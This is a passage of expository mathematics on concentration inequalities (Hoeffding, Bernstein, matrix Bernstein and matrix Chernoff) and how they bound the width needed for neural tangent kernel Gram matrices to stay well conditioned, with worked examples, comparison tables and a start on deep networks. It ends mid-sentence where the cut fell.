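The ReLU feature Gram matrix has the same difficulty even when the output weights are ±1. Its diagonal terms are max(w_r·x_i, 0)², which is the square of a standard Gaussian with probability 1/2 and zero otherwise. When a_r is a standard Gaussian, a_r² multiplied by the indicator that the neuron is active has the same distribution.

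*Sub-exponential* random variables are those for which the exponential still has a good bound when s is small. In the definition that Jentzen and Kröger use, X is sub-exponential with parameters (ν, b) if it has a finite mean and

E exp(s(X − E X)) ≤ exp(s²ν²/2) whenever |s| < 1/b.

The parameter ν acts like a standard deviation, and b limits the range of s. A bounded variable satisfies the same inequality for every s, with ν = R/2.

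Averaging m independent copies of X changes the parameters to ν/√m and b/m. Markov's inequality, applied as before, then gives a form of *Bernstein's inequality*:

P(|X̄ − E X| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−(m/2) min(ε²/ν², ε/b)).

The minimum separates two ranges of ε. The best value of s for a single copy is ε/ν². If ε is at most ν²/b, the argument can use this value, or values arbitrarily close to it, and the probability falls like a Gaussian tail, with ε² in the exponent. If ε is larger, s has to stay below 1/b, and the exponent grows only in proportion to ε. Large errors are then more likely than under a Gaussian tail, because a few neurons with very large weights can cause them.

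Jentzen and Kröger show that a² times an independent indicator is sub-exponential with parameters (2, 4) for any probability of the indicator, so the boundary between the two ranges is at ε = 2²/4 = 1. A Gram matrix proof requires the error in every entry to be within a small fraction of λ₀, far below 1, so only the Gaussian range matters. Gaussian output weights therefore change the sufficient width only by a constant factor.

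In the running example, the bound for one entry becomes 2 exp(−mε²/8), compared with 2 exp(−2mε²) for weights of ±1. The sufficient width rises by a factor of 16, from 461 to 7,370, although the true variance of a diagonal entry rises only by a factor of 5. The rest of the increase arises because the parameter ν = 2 is well above the standard deviation of a single term, which is about 1.12.

Some activations produce tails too heavy even for Bernstein's inequality. With σ(z) = z², the diagonal terms of the feature Gram matrix have the form z⁴ with z Gaussian, and E[exp(sz⁴)] is infinite for every s > 0.

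### The lemma of Jentzen and Kröger

Jentzen and Kröger apply this argument to networks with Gaussian output weights and trained hidden biases that start at zero. The gradient with respect to a bias adds 1 to every inner product. For ReLU and a single output, and after division by m times the variance of the output weights, the entries of their Gram matrix are

(1 + x_i·x_j) (1/m) Σ_r a_r² 1{neuron r is active on both inputs},

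where the a_r are now standard Gaussian. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the mean of this matrix, which differs from λ₀ because of the biases, and let no input be longer than C. The lemma states that if

m ≥ 128 (1 + C²)² n² λ^(−2) log(2n²/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every entry lies within λ/(4n) of its mean. The operator norm of the deviation is then at most λ/4.

The proof takes four steps.

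1. Since 1 + x_i·x_j is at most 1 + C², it is enough for the average of the terms a_r² 1{…} to lie within ε = λ/(4(1 + C²)n) of its mean.
2. Each of these terms is sub-exponential with parameters (2, 4), because the output weight is independent of whether the neuron is active.
3. Bernstein's inequality in its Gaussian range bounds the failure probability of one entry by 2 exp(−mε²/8). The condition on m makes this at most δ/n².
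4. The union bound over all n² entries gives δ in total, and the Frobenius norm turns the entrywise errors into λ/4.

The original condition on the width also contains a maximum, which covers the exponential range. This maximum has no effect for ReLU because the eigenvalue λ cannot exceed a diagonal entry of the mean matrix, which is at most (1 + C²)/2, so ε is always below 1.

With biases, the mean matrix of the running example has 1 on the diagonal and 1/2 off it, so λ = 1/2. For C = 1 and δ = 0.01, the lemma requires about 54,800 neurons.

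Jentzen and Kröger state the lemma for any continuous piecewise linear activation. For an activation with several pieces of nonzero slope, their proof splits each entry into one sum per pair of pieces and treats these sums as independent, although they share the same neurons. The printed constants are therefore unreliable in that case, but the order of the width is still correct because a² times any bounded independent factor is sub-exponential. ReLU is unaffected because it has only one piece of nonzero slope.

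### What weaker inequalities cost

Markov's inequality can also bound the error directly, without exponentials. Applied to a squared deviation, it becomes *Chebyshev's inequality*, which needs only the variance. For a whole matrix, the natural choice is the squared Frobenius norm. With output weights ±1, each entry has variance at most 1/(4m), so the mean of the squared norm is at most n²/(4m), and

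P(‖K − M‖_F ≥ λ₀/2) ≤ n²/(mλ₀²).

A width of n²λ₀^(−2)/δ is therefore enough. The factor n²λ₀^(−2) is the same as before, and the factor log n disappears because the argument uses no union bound. However, the dependence on δ is now a factor 1/δ instead of a logarithm. The table gives the sufficient widths for the running example, using the exact variances in the Chebyshev rows.

| Output weights | Inequality | Width for δ = 0.01 | Width for δ = 10^(−6) |
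|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | Hoeffding | 461 | 1,124 |
| ±1 | Chebyshev | 2,200 | 22 million |
| Gaussian | Bernstein | 7,370 | 17,980 |
| Gaussian | Chebyshev | 10,600 | 106 million |

Chebyshev's inequality can still be the better choice when a modest guarantee is enough. For 1,000 inputs, output weights ±1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 40% less width than Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound.

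Powers of 1/δ accumulate in longer proofs. Du and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for the initial matrix, but they use Markov's for the squared length of the initial residual and for the change in the matrix when small weight movements switch some neurons between active and inactive. Together these steps lead their convergence theorem to require a width of n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), up to a constant. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 10^(−6) multiplies that width by 10¹². Jentzen and Kröger's convergence theorem also contains powers of 1/δ, for the same reason.

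Du and colleagues chose the simplest inequalities to keep the proof clean and expected sharper ones to improve the result. Song and Yang confirmed this by using the independence of the neurons throughout the same overall proof, which reduced the required width to order n⁴ log³(n/δ)/λ₀⁴.

The count of switching neurons illustrates the gain. It calls for a second form of Bernstein's inequality, for terms that have variance v and never differ from their mean by more than B:

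P(|Z̄ − E Z̄| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−mε²/(2v + 2Bε/3)).

Bernstein's inequality improves on Hoeffding's when the variance is much smaller than the range of the terms would allow, as it is for rare events. Suppose that each of 10,000 neurons has a 1% chance of starting so close to its switching point that a small movement could flip it. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that at least 2% of the neurons start this close by 1/2. The one-sided versions of Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities, which omit the factor 2, give bounds of 0.14 and about 5 × 10^(−17) respectively.

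### Where the method wastes width

Even with the best scalar inequality, the entrywise method can overestimate the necessary width m by a factor of n. This is because the Frobenius norm can lose a factor of √n, as Song and Yang point out, and the error shrinks like 1/√m.

The entry-by-entry bound is very loose for orthogonal inputs. Every off-diagonal entry of K is zero in this case, so the smallest eigenvalue of K is its smallest diagonal entry. Each diagonal entry is an average of m fair coin flips, and λ₀ = 1/2. By the one-sided Hoeffding inequality, 8 log(n/δ) neurons are enough to keep all n diagonal entries above 1/4 with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.01 that is 93 neurons, whereas the general formula gives 147 million.

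An easy way to remove part of this gap is to use the actual length of the interval over which each entry can vary, |x_i·x_j|, instead of the length 1 that the general formula assumes. This replaces n² in the formula with the sum of (x_i·x_j)² over all pairs, including i = j. For orthogonal inputs this sum is n, and the width falls from 147 million to about 147,000. Most of the remaining gap comes from using the Frobenius norm. In the running example the sum is 2.5 instead of 4, which lowers the width from 461 to 288.

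The improvement is large when inputs are nearly orthogonal. Du and colleagues ran their experiments on 1,000 random points from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions. For these inputs, the sum is about 2,000 and λ₀ is close to 1/4, so the sufficient width for δ = 0.01 falls from about 590 million to 1.2 million. In their sharpest convergence theorem, Song and Yang similarly assume that |x_i·x_j| is at most θ/√n for distinct inputs. For inputs of length 1, this keeps the sum below (1 + θ²)n. But if typical cosines are around 0.5, the sum is still about n²/4.

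The method also ignores the direction of the deviation, because Weyl's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the whole deviation lowers the smallest eigenvalue. In the running example, much of the random error changes both diagonal entries and the off-diagonal entry together, which mainly affects the eigenvector (1, 1), whose eigenvalue of 2/3 is well above the required 1/6. Along (1, −1), a neuron contributes 1/2 if it is active on at least one input and 0 otherwise, so only the fraction of such neurons matters. Counting exactly over all the ways 18 neurons can fall into the four activity cases gives a probability of 0.9% that the smallest eigenvalue is below 1/6, so 18 neurons meet the target for which the entrywise bound required 461.

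Avoiding both losses requires an inequality for the random matrix as a whole. *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2019) uses one to reduce the sufficient width to order n log(n/δ)/λ₀.

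## Bounding the whole matrix at once

A single neuron determines every entry of its contribution H(w), but the entrywise method does not use this fact. Treating each H(w) as a single matrix requires a tail bound for averages of random matrices. The proof of such a bound is like that of Hoeffding's inequality. We take an exponential, apply Markov's inequality, and then use independence to separate the neurons, which is the only step that is hard for matrices.

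### The trace of the matrix exponential

The exponential of a symmetric matrix has the same eigenvectors as the matrix itself, and an eigenvalue λ of the matrix becomes e^λ. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Let S be a sum of independent symmetric random matrices X_1, …, X_m with mean zero, and let s > 0. All eigenvalues of exp(sS) are positive, so the largest one is at most the trace. Markov's inequality then gives

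P(λ_max(S) ≥ t) ≤ e^(−st) E tr exp(sS).

The trace of an n × n matrix with positive eigenvalues is at most n times its largest eigenvalue. Bounding the largest eigenvalue by the trace therefore loosens the bound by at most a factor of n, and this step replaces the union bound over all the entries.

For numbers, the next step uses the identity e^(a+b) = e^a e^b. For symmetric matrices, this identity holds only if the two matrices commute, meaning that their product is the same in either order. The contributions of two neurons usually do not commute. In the running example, a neuron active only on x_1 contributes a matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. A neuron active on both inputs contributes a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 1/2 off it. Their product has rows (1, 1/2) and (0, 0) in one order, and rows (1, 0) and (1/2, 0) in the other.

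The Golden–Thompson inequality, a result from statistical physics, partly replaces the identity: tr exp(A + B) ≤ tr(exp(A) exp(B)). The corresponding inequality for three matrices is false. Ahlswede and Winter, who introduced the method in 2002 in work on quantum channels, therefore split off one matrix at a time. Tropp found a sharper argument in *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices* (2010), based on a theorem that Lieb had proved in 1973. Lieb's theorem states that for any fixed symmetric matrix F, the function

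A ↦ tr exp(F + log A)

is concave on matrices with positive eigenvalues, which means that its value at an average is at least the average of its values. Setting A = e^X for a random symmetric matrix X gives

E tr exp(F + X) ≤ tr exp(F + log E e^X).

Tropp applies this inequality to one summand at a time, with F containing all the others. After m steps, the result is

E tr exp(sS) ≤ tr exp(Σ_r log E exp(sX_r)).

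For numbers, this is an equality, by the same product rule used to prove Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality is enough for matrices because its right-hand side depends only on the distribution of each summand separately.

Tropp's monograph *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) compares the two arguments. They give equivalent estimates when all the summands have the same distribution, as they do for the neurons of a single random hidden layer. When the distributions differ, the older argument's bound can be weaker by a factor of n in the exponent.

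### Matrix Bernstein

For the Gram matrix, the summands are X_r = H(w_r) − M, and their average is K − M. The matrix Bernstein inequality needs two numbers:

- the range R, an upper bound on the operator norm of H(w) − M for every w;
- the variance v, the operator norm of the matrix V = E(H(w) − M)².

It states that

P(‖K − M‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2n exp(−mt²/(2v + 2Rt/3)).

For n = 1 this is the scalar Bernstein inequality, with the same constants. The proof expands exp(sX) as a power series. The linear term has mean zero, and for k ≥ 2 the matrix X^k is at most R^(k−2) X², where "A is at most B" means that B − A has no negative eigenvalue. Summing the series shows that log E exp(sX) is at most (s²/2)/(1 − sR/3) times V, for s below 3/R. Tropp's inequality allows m of these bounds to be added, and setting s = t/(v + Rt/3) gives the exponent above for the largest eigenvalue of K − M. Applying the same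 argument to M − K gives the factor 2.

Solving for the width gives

m ≥ (2v/t² + 2R/(3t)) log(2n/δ).

For a unit vector u, uᵀVu is the mean squared length of (H(w) − M)u, a single neuron's error in the direction u. The variance v is the largest of these values. The mean squared Frobenius norm of K − M is tr(V)/m, so it adds up the errors in n perpendicular directions. Since v lies between tr(V)/n and tr(V), the matrix inequality can reduce the required width by a factor of up to n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

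In the running example, V has diagonal entries 11/36 and off-diagonal entries 1/6, so v = 17/36. The range is R = 5/6, attained by a neuron active on both inputs. With t = 1/6 and δ = 0.01, 224 neurons are enough, compared with 461 for the entrywise bound.

The factor n inside the logarithm is sometimes necessary. For orthogonal inputs, K − M is diagonal and its n entries are independent, each with standard deviation 0.5/√m. The largest absolute value among them is typically about √(log(2n)/(2m)). Matrix Bernstein also bounds the mean of ‖K − M‖, and the leading term of that bound, √(2v log(2n)/m), equals this value when v = 1/4. Tropp (2026) explains in *Applied Random Matrix Theory* that this bound cannot improve much without further information about the random matrix. Newer inequalities remove the logarithm from the leading term for some sums whose terms are far from commuting, but they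 require detailed knowledge of the variances, which is often unavailable in applications.

### Which data benefit

Song and Yang applied matrix Bernstein to the ReLU network with trained hidden weights. They write α for the bound on the size of H(w) − M and β for the bound on its variance, so α and β correspond to R and v. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation K − M has operator norm at most λ₀/4 if m is at least a constant times

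(β/λ₀² + α/λ₀) log(n/δ).

In the worst case, α is of order n and β is of order n², so the width is of the same order as in the entrywise bound. It is smaller when the data make β much smaller than n².

The input Gram matrix shows when this happens. Let g be its largest eigenvalue, which for inputs of length 1 lies between 1 (all inputs orthogonal) and n (all inputs parallel). The contribution H(w) is the input Gram matrix with zeros in the rows and columns of the inputs on which the neuron is inactive. Its eigenvalues therefore lie between 0 and g, and α is at most g. It also follows that H(w)² is at most gH(w). Taking means shows that V = E H(w)² − M² is at most gM, so

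β ≤ g λ_max(M) ≤ g²/2.

The last step uses Schur's inequality for entrywise products, since M is the entrywise product of the input Gram matrix and a matrix of probabilities with 1/2 on its diagonal. A width of order (g/λ₀)² log(n/δ) is therefore sufficient. The refined entrywise bound, which uses the actual range of each entry, has the sum of all (x_i·x_j)² in place of g². This sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the input Gram matrix, so it is at least g².

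Matrix Bernstein therefore helps most when the inputs spread over many directions. Song and Yang's simplest example is a set of orthogonal inputs, for which α = 1/2, β = 1/4 and λ₀ = 1/2. For 1,000 such inputs and δ = 0.01, a tolerance of λ₀/2 requires 114 neurons. Counting active neurons directly gave 93.

They also tested 100 random unit inputs in dimension 20. Across 1,000 random neurons, the norm of H(w) − M never exceeded 6, although the worst case for 100 inputs is of order 100. This maximum covers only the sampled neurons. The inequality α ≤ g gives a bound for all neurons, and g is typically about 10 for such inputs.

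Inputs that share a common direction benefit little. Suppose there are 1,000 unit inputs, with an angle of 60 degrees between each pair. The mean matrix has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 everywhere else, so λ₀ = 1/3, as in the running example. The largest eigenvalue of M is now 167, with eigenvector (1, …, 1). The number of inputs on which a random neuron is active is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1,000, so the neurons' contributions in this direction vary widely. The variance v is about 35,000, more than half the trace of V, and the sufficient width is 31 million.

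A better inequality could not reduce that number very far. In the direction of (1, …, 1), the deviation of K from M has standard deviation 149/√m. By the normal approximation, keeping it below λ₀/2 = 1/6 with probability 99% takes about 5 million neurons. This requirement does not help protect the smallest eigenvalue, because it makes K match an eigenvalue of 167 to within 0.1%, and the smallest eigenvalue belongs to entirely different directions.

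### Matrix Chernoff

The *matrix Chernoff inequality* bounds the smallest eigenvalue of K directly. Unlike matrix Bernstein, it uses the fact that each neuron's contribution has no negative eigenvalues, so no neuron can cancel what others add in any direction. The smallest eigenvalue can therefore be low only if too few neurons contribute in some direction.

Suppose that all eigenvalues of H(w) lie between 0 and B for every w. The derivation takes four steps.

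1. For a number h between 0 and B, the convex function e^(−sh) lies below the straight line through its values at 0 and B. This means that e^(−sh) ≤ 1 − ch, with c = (1 − e^(−sB))/B.
2. The inequality holds for every eigenvalue of H(w), so exp(−sH(w)) is at most I − cH(w), where I is the identity matrix. Taking means, E exp(−sH(w)) is at most I − cM, which is at most exp(−cM).
3. Tropp's inequality combines the m neurons into E tr exp(−smK) ≤ tr exp(−cmM). The trace on the right is at most n exp(−cmλ₀).
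4. If the smallest eigenvalue of K is at most λ₀/2, the trace of exp(−smK) is at least exp(−smλ₀/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most n exp(smλ₀/2 − cmλ₀). With s = (log 2)/B, the constant c is 1/(2B) and the exponent is about −0.153mλ₀/B.

Rounding 0.153 down to 1/8 gives

P(λ_min(K) ≤ λ₀/2) ≤ n exp(−mλ₀/(8B)).

For ReLU with trained hidden weights and unit inputs, B is at most n, so the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 with probability at least 1 − δ if

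m ≥ 8(n/λ₀) log(n/δ).

In the running example this gives 255 neurons. The unrounded constant gives 208.

The required width is linear in n and has a factor of 1/λ₀, compared with 1/λ₀² from matrix Bernstein. The improvement comes from the small variance in directions where M has small eigenvalues. If u is a unit eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ₀, then uᵀH(w)u lies between 0 and B and has mean λ₀, so its variance is at most Bλ₀. A deviation of λ₀/2 is rare once its square is well above Bλ₀/m, which requires a width of order B/λ₀. In directions with larger eigenvalues the variance may be much larger, but uᵀKu must also deviate much further to fall to λ₀/2.

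The same width also guarantees the stronger bound uᵀKu ≥ ½uᵀMu for all vectors u at once, so every eigenvalue of K is at least half the corresponding eigenvalue of M. Multiplying H(w) by M^(−1/2) on both sides gives a random matrix whose mean is the identity and whose eigenvalues are at most B/λ₀. Applying the matrix Chernoff bound to these matrices gives the inequality, with the same exponent as before.

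Keeping a different fraction 1 − ε of λ₀ changes the constant from 8 to 2/ε². *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) uses the constant 32, which corresponds to keeping 3λ₀/4. It studies networks that learn to match both a function's values and k of its directional derivatives at each input. The Gram matrix then has n(k + 1) rows, and the sufficient width is (32/λ₀) n(k + 1) log(n(k + 1)/δ).

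The bound B = n is often loose, and for this network the largest eigenvalue g of the input Gram matrix can replace it. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) applies matrix Chernoff to the gradients of a one-hidden-layer network with a bound proportional to g. The width condition of Karhadkar and colleagues also has the form B/λ₀, with B = g and their lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue in place of λ₀.

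An example in Tropp's monograph shows that the logarithm in the Chernoff width is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose each summand has a single nonzero entry, equal to n, at a random position on the diagonal. The mean is the identity, so λ₀ = 1 and B = n. The sum is nonsingular only once every diagonal position has been drawn. This is the coupon collector's problem, which takes about n log n draws. Matrix Chernoff gives the same threshold, including the constant.

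When B is infinite, as with Gaussian output weights, the smallest eigenvalue of K can still be bounded from below by leaving some neurons out of the sum. This cannot raise the eigenvalue, so a lower bound for the remaining neurons also holds for the full network. With trained hidden weights, leaving out all neurons with |a_r| > 3 lowers the mean matrix by 3% and makes B equal to 9n. The sufficient width is then about ten times as large as for output weights of ±1. In the running example, that is about 2,500 neurons, compared with 7,370 for the entrywise bound.

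Matrix Chernoff does not show that K is close to M, so some arguments still need matrix Bernstein. *Over-parametrized neural networks as under-determined linear systems* (2020) uses matrix Chernoff to bound the smallest and largest eigenvalues of a random Gram matrix, and matrix Bernstein to show how well that matrix approximates its infinite-width limit.

### Comparing the widths

The table gives the number of neurons each method needs to keep the smallest eigenvalue above λ₀/2 with δ = 0.01. The network uses ReLU, output weights of ±1 and trained hidden weights. All inputs have length 1.

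| Method | 2 inputs at 60° | 1,000 orthogonal inputs | 1,000 random inputs, d = 1,000 | 1,000 inputs, all pairs at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrywise, general formula | 461 | 147 million | 590 million | 332 million |
| Entrywise, actual ranges | 288 | 147,000 | 1.2 million | 83 million |
| Matrix Bernstein | 224 | 114 | 8,100 | 31 million |
| Matrix Chernoff, B = n | 255 | 184,000 | 368,000 | 276,000 |
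| Matrix Chernoff, B = g | 191 | 185 | 1,500 | 138,000 |

For the random inputs, λ₀ is about 1/4, g is about 4 and λ_max(M) is about 1.25. The Bernstein entry in the random-input column uses the upper bounds R ≤ g and v ≤ gλ_max(M). The other Bernstein entries use the actual values of R and v.

The choice of method hardly matters with two inputs, but with 1,000 it can change the width by a factor of more than a million. Matrix Bernstein does best for orthogonal inputs, where all eigenvalues of M are equal and closeness in every direction requires no extra width. Matrix Chernoff has the greatest advantage in the last column, where the largest eigenvalue of M is 501 times the smallest. It is also the only method in the table that keeps the width below 400,000 for every data set using no information about the data beyond n and λ₀.

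All of these widths are upper bounds on the width needed. For the two inputs at 60 degrees, the exact count is 18 neurons, about a tenth of the smallest entry in that column.

*Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) makes the same comparison for networks trained to satisfy differential equations. The entrywise argument requires a width of order n²λ₀^(−2) log(n/δ), and the Chernoff argument requires a width of order nλ₀^(−1) log(n/δ). The Chernoff width is never of larger order, because λ₀ cannot exceed the average diagonal entry of the mean matrix.

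Comparing formulas from different papers directly can be misleading. If the training loss is an average over the n inputs instead of a sum, it is natural to divide the Gram matrix by n, which also divides λ₀ by n. In terms of this smaller λ₀, the two widths are λ₀^(−2) log(n/δ) and λ₀^(−1) log(n/δ), which give the same numbers of neurons as before without the factors of n in front.

### Zhu's variance estimates for tanh

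Matrix Bernstein gives tighter bounds for smaller valid values of v. Many proofs use the simplest valid choice, v = R², because no neuron's squared deviation can exceed R². Zhu found how much this choice loosens the bound while checking the concentration proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step. The work included formal proofs of Lieb's theorem and matrix Bernstein. Because the formal statement takes the variance as a separate parameter, Zhu could insert a smaller value without proving the inequality again.

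For the tanh network with both layers trained, Zhu's bound of 2n on a neuron's contribution gives a standard variance of 4n². The operator norm of E H(w)² is sharper, and Zhu points out that using it in place of 4n² is a classical refinement. This norm is at least v because V = E H(w)² − M². The table shows the effect of the replacement for t = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, over ten random sets of inputs in each case.

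| | 16 inputs, d = 8 | 32 inputs, d = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard variance, 4n² | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Estimated variance, median | 19.7 | 33.6 |
| Width with the standard variance | 400,108 | 1,724,321 |
| Width with the estimated variance, median | 8,903 | 16,797 |
| Range of that width over the ten sets | 7,499–11,225 | 14,244–18,263 |

The median reduction is a factor of 45 for 16 inputs and 103 for 32 inputs. The standard variance is so loose because it would be correct only if every neuron had the largest possible error, always in the same direction. Most neurons contribute far less than 2n, and their strongest directions differ, so the average of H(w)² spreads over many directions.

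Part of the gap arises because the bound 2n is loose. For a unit input, a neuron's diagonal entry is u + (1 − u)², where u is the square of tanh(w·x). This equals 1 − u(1 − u), which is at most 1, so the trace of H(w), and therefore its largest eigenvalue, is at most n. Replacing 2n with n would divide the standard variance by four.

Lean certifies the inequality for any valid variance, but not the variances in the table, which Zhu estimated by averaging over 400,000 random neurons for each set of inputs. If an estimate is too low, the resulting width is too small to justify the guarantee. As a check, Zhu added a margin of three standard errors, which raised the largest widths only to 11,309 and 18,618. The margin is heuristic, with no stated probability of being large enough.

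The estimates also depend on keeping the inputs fixed. Averaging over random inputs would make the standard variance appear 268 and 652 times too large, instead of about 52 and 122 times, because tanh is an odd function and the off-diagonal entries of E H(w)² cancel in that average. The guarantee concerns a particular data set, for which these entries do not cancel.

A tolerance of 0.3 is too large to protect the smallest eigenvalue in these examples, since λ₀ is between 0.048 and 0.086. Zhu therefore also computed the widths for t = λ₀/2:

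| | 16 inputs, d = 8 | 32 inputs, d = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard variance | 33–61 million | 85–210 million |
| Estimated variance | 550,000–1.4 million | 590,000–1.9 million |

Zhu's formally verified convergence theorem needs even more neurons for this step. It still uses the standard variance, and it allows only λ₀/4 for each half of the tangent Gram matrix. The resulting widths are 180 to 270 million for 16 inputs and 390 to 900 million for 32 inputs.

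The matrix Chernoff bound would reduce these numbers much further, without requiring an estimate of the variance. With B = n and Zhu's values of λ₀, it gives widths of about 29,000 to 39,000 for 16 inputs and 48,000 to 77,000 for 32 inputs. These figures include the factor of 2 for Zhu's paired neurons and also depend on numerical estimates of λ₀.

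## Deep networks: carrying the bound from layer to layer

From the second hidden layer on, neurons share random inputs and are not independent, so the tail bounds for one hidden layer do not apply directly. If we hold the earlier weights fixed, the neurons in a layer are independent, because only their own weights are still random. A proof can therefore handle one layer at a time, but errors from earlier layers carry over to later ones.

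For the two inputs at 60 degrees, the cosine between the feature vectors in an infinitely wide ReLU network is 0.609 after the first hidden layer and 0.684 after the second. Suppose a finite first layer gives 0.65 instead. As the second layer widens, its cosine then approaches 0.713 rather than 0.684, so widening that layer cannot correct the error from the first.

### The recursion for the mean matrices

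Let h_0(x) = x, and let the hidden layers compute

h_l(x) = √(2/m) σ(W_l h_(l−1)(x)) for l = 1, …, L − 1.

The output is f(x) = a·h_(L−1)(x). The entries of the W_l and a are independent standard Gaussians, the inputs have length 1, and the depth L counts the layers of weights, including a. ReLU removes half of the squared signal on average, and the factor 2 restores it, so feature vectors have typical length 1 at every depth. This factor also makes the entries below twice as large as in the earlier formulas for one hidden layer.

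The recursion starts from the input Gram matrix M_0. For each pair of inputs i and j, let (u, v) be a Gaussian pair with mean zero whose variances and covariance are the entries (i, i), (j, j) and (i, j) of M_(l−1). Then

M_l(i, j) = 2 E[σ(u)σ(v)] and S_l(i, j) = 2 E[σ'(u)σ'(v)].

M_l is the mean feature matrix of layer l, and S_l contains the slope averages. The mean tangent matrix follows from T_0 = M_0 and

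T_l = T_(l−1) ∘ S_l + M_l,

where ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The gradients of the older weights now pass through one more layer, which multiplies their contribution by S_l. The new output weights contribute M_l. After the last hidden layer, T_(L−1) is the mean tangent matrix of the whole network. Nguyen and colleagues unroll the recursion into a sum with one term for each layer of weights:

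T_(L−1) = M_(L−1) + Σ_l M_l ∘ S_(l+1) ∘ … ∘ S_(L−1), with l running from 0 to L − 2.

For ReLU, both averages have closed forms. If θ is the angle between the previous layer's two feature vectors, the slope average is 1 − θ/π and the new cosine is (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π. The running example gives the following values.

| Hidden layers | Cosine of the features | Slope average | Tangent matrix, diagonal | Tangent matrix, off-diagonal | Its smallest eigenvalue |
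|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.667 | 2 | 0.942 | 1.058 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 0.708 | 3 | 1.351 | 1.649 |
| 3 | 0.738 | 0.740 | 4 | 1.738 | 2.262 |

The features become more similar with depth, so the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix falls from 0.5 to 0.26. The smallest eigenvalue of the tangent matrix still rises, because every layer of weights adds a term to that matrix.

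These matrices are infinite-width limits. With more than one hidden layer, the exact expectation at finite width differs slightly from the limit, because the average over a layer's random weights is a nonlinear function of the random Gram matrix from the layer below.

### Lipschitz functions of Gaussian variables

The activations of a layer depend on a very large number of weights. A function F is *Lipschitz* with constant Λ if |F(u) − F(v)| ≤ Λ|u − v| for all u and v. If g is a vector of independent standard Gaussians, every such function satisfies

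P(|F(g) − E F(g)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2Λ²)).

The bound does not depend on the number of variables, so it is the same for a function of a million Gaussians as for a function of one with the same Lipschitz constant.

For example, if the previous layer is fixed and its feature vector h for some input has length 1, the next layer's feature vector has length √(2/m)|σ(Wh)|. If W changes to W', the vector σ(Wh) changes by at most |(W − W')h|, since the slope of ReLU never exceeds 1, and |(W − W')h| is at most the Frobenius norm of W − W'. The length is therefore a Lipschitz function of the weights with constant √(2/m), and it deviates from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−mt²/4). A layer of 1,000 neurons on top of another such layer has a million weights, but the length of its feature vector differs from its mean by 0.15 or more with probability below 1%.

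Inner products reduce to lengths because h·h' = (|h + h'|² − |h − h'|²)/4. The lengths of h_l(x_i) + h_l(x_j) and h_l(x_i) − h_l(x_j) are also Lipschitz functions of W_l, with constants at most twice as large. Bounding these two lengths is therefore an alternative to the sub-exponential bounds for the feature Gram matrix.

### The induction over layers

The proof for the feature matrices repeats the same steps at every layer.

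1. Fix the weights of layers 1 to l − 1. For a neuron in layer l with weights w, the pair w·h_(l−1)(x_i) and w·h_(l−1)(x_j) is Gaussian, and its covariances are entries of the random feature matrix of layer l − 1.
2. The m neurons are now independent, so each entry of the new feature matrix is close to its conditional mean. This conditional mean is the recursion applied to the random matrix of layer l − 1 instead of to M_(l−1).
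3. Bound the difference between the recursion applied to the random matrix and the recursion applied to M_(l−1). This is the inherited error.
4. Add the two errors, and take a union bound over all pairs of inputs and all layers. With L layers the logarithm becomes log(Ln²/δ), so depth has little effect through this step.

The third step determines how the error grows with depth. For ReLU, suppose that every entry of the previous matrix is off by at most a small ε. Differentiating the closed formula shows that each new entry changes by at most

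ε (1 − (θ − sin θ)/π)

to first order in ε. The factor in brackets never exceeds 1, and at 60 degrees it is 0.94. Inherited errors in the ReLU features therefore add up from layer to layer but do not multiply. If each layer contributes a new error of at most ε, the error after l layers is at most about lε.

Other activations can amplify errors. For tanh, scaled so that the features keep length 1, an error in the cosine between two nearly parallel feature vectors grows by a factor of about 1.18 per layer, or about fivefold over ten layers. General proofs allow errors to grow by a constant factor C per layer, so many width requirements contain a factor that is exponential in the depth L.

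The slope averages of ReLU are more sensitive to errors in the cosine than its features are. The derivative of 1 − θ/π with respect to the cosine has absolute value 1/(π sin θ), which is 0.37 at 60 degrees and 18 at 1 degree. For parallel vectors the derivative is infinite, and a cosine error of ε can change the slope average by about √(2ε)/π, so an error of 0.0001 can change it by about 0.0045.

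### The backward half of the gradient

The tangent matrix also needs the derivatives that run backwards through the network. For one input x, the gradient with respect to W_l is the product of a column and a row, b_l(x) h_(l−1)(x)ᵀ. Here b_l(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs of the activation functions in layer l. The contribution of W_l to the tangent matrix therefore has entries

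(h_(l−1)(x_i)·h_(l−1)(x_j)) (b_l(x_i)·b_l(x_j)).

The induction over the features controls the first factor. The second factor should be close to the product of the slope averages from layer l to layer L − 1, but the conditioning argument does not apply directly. The weights that carry the derivatives backwards also determine which neurons are active, so fixing the forward pass leaves no independent randomness for the backward pass.

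Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two roles of these weights, following an approach of Xu and Zhu. Let J_k(x) be the matrix of derivatives of h_k(x) with respect to the inputs of the activation functions in layer l, and let A_k = J_k(x_i)J_k(x_j)ᵀ. In the normalisation used here, adding layer k + 1 gives

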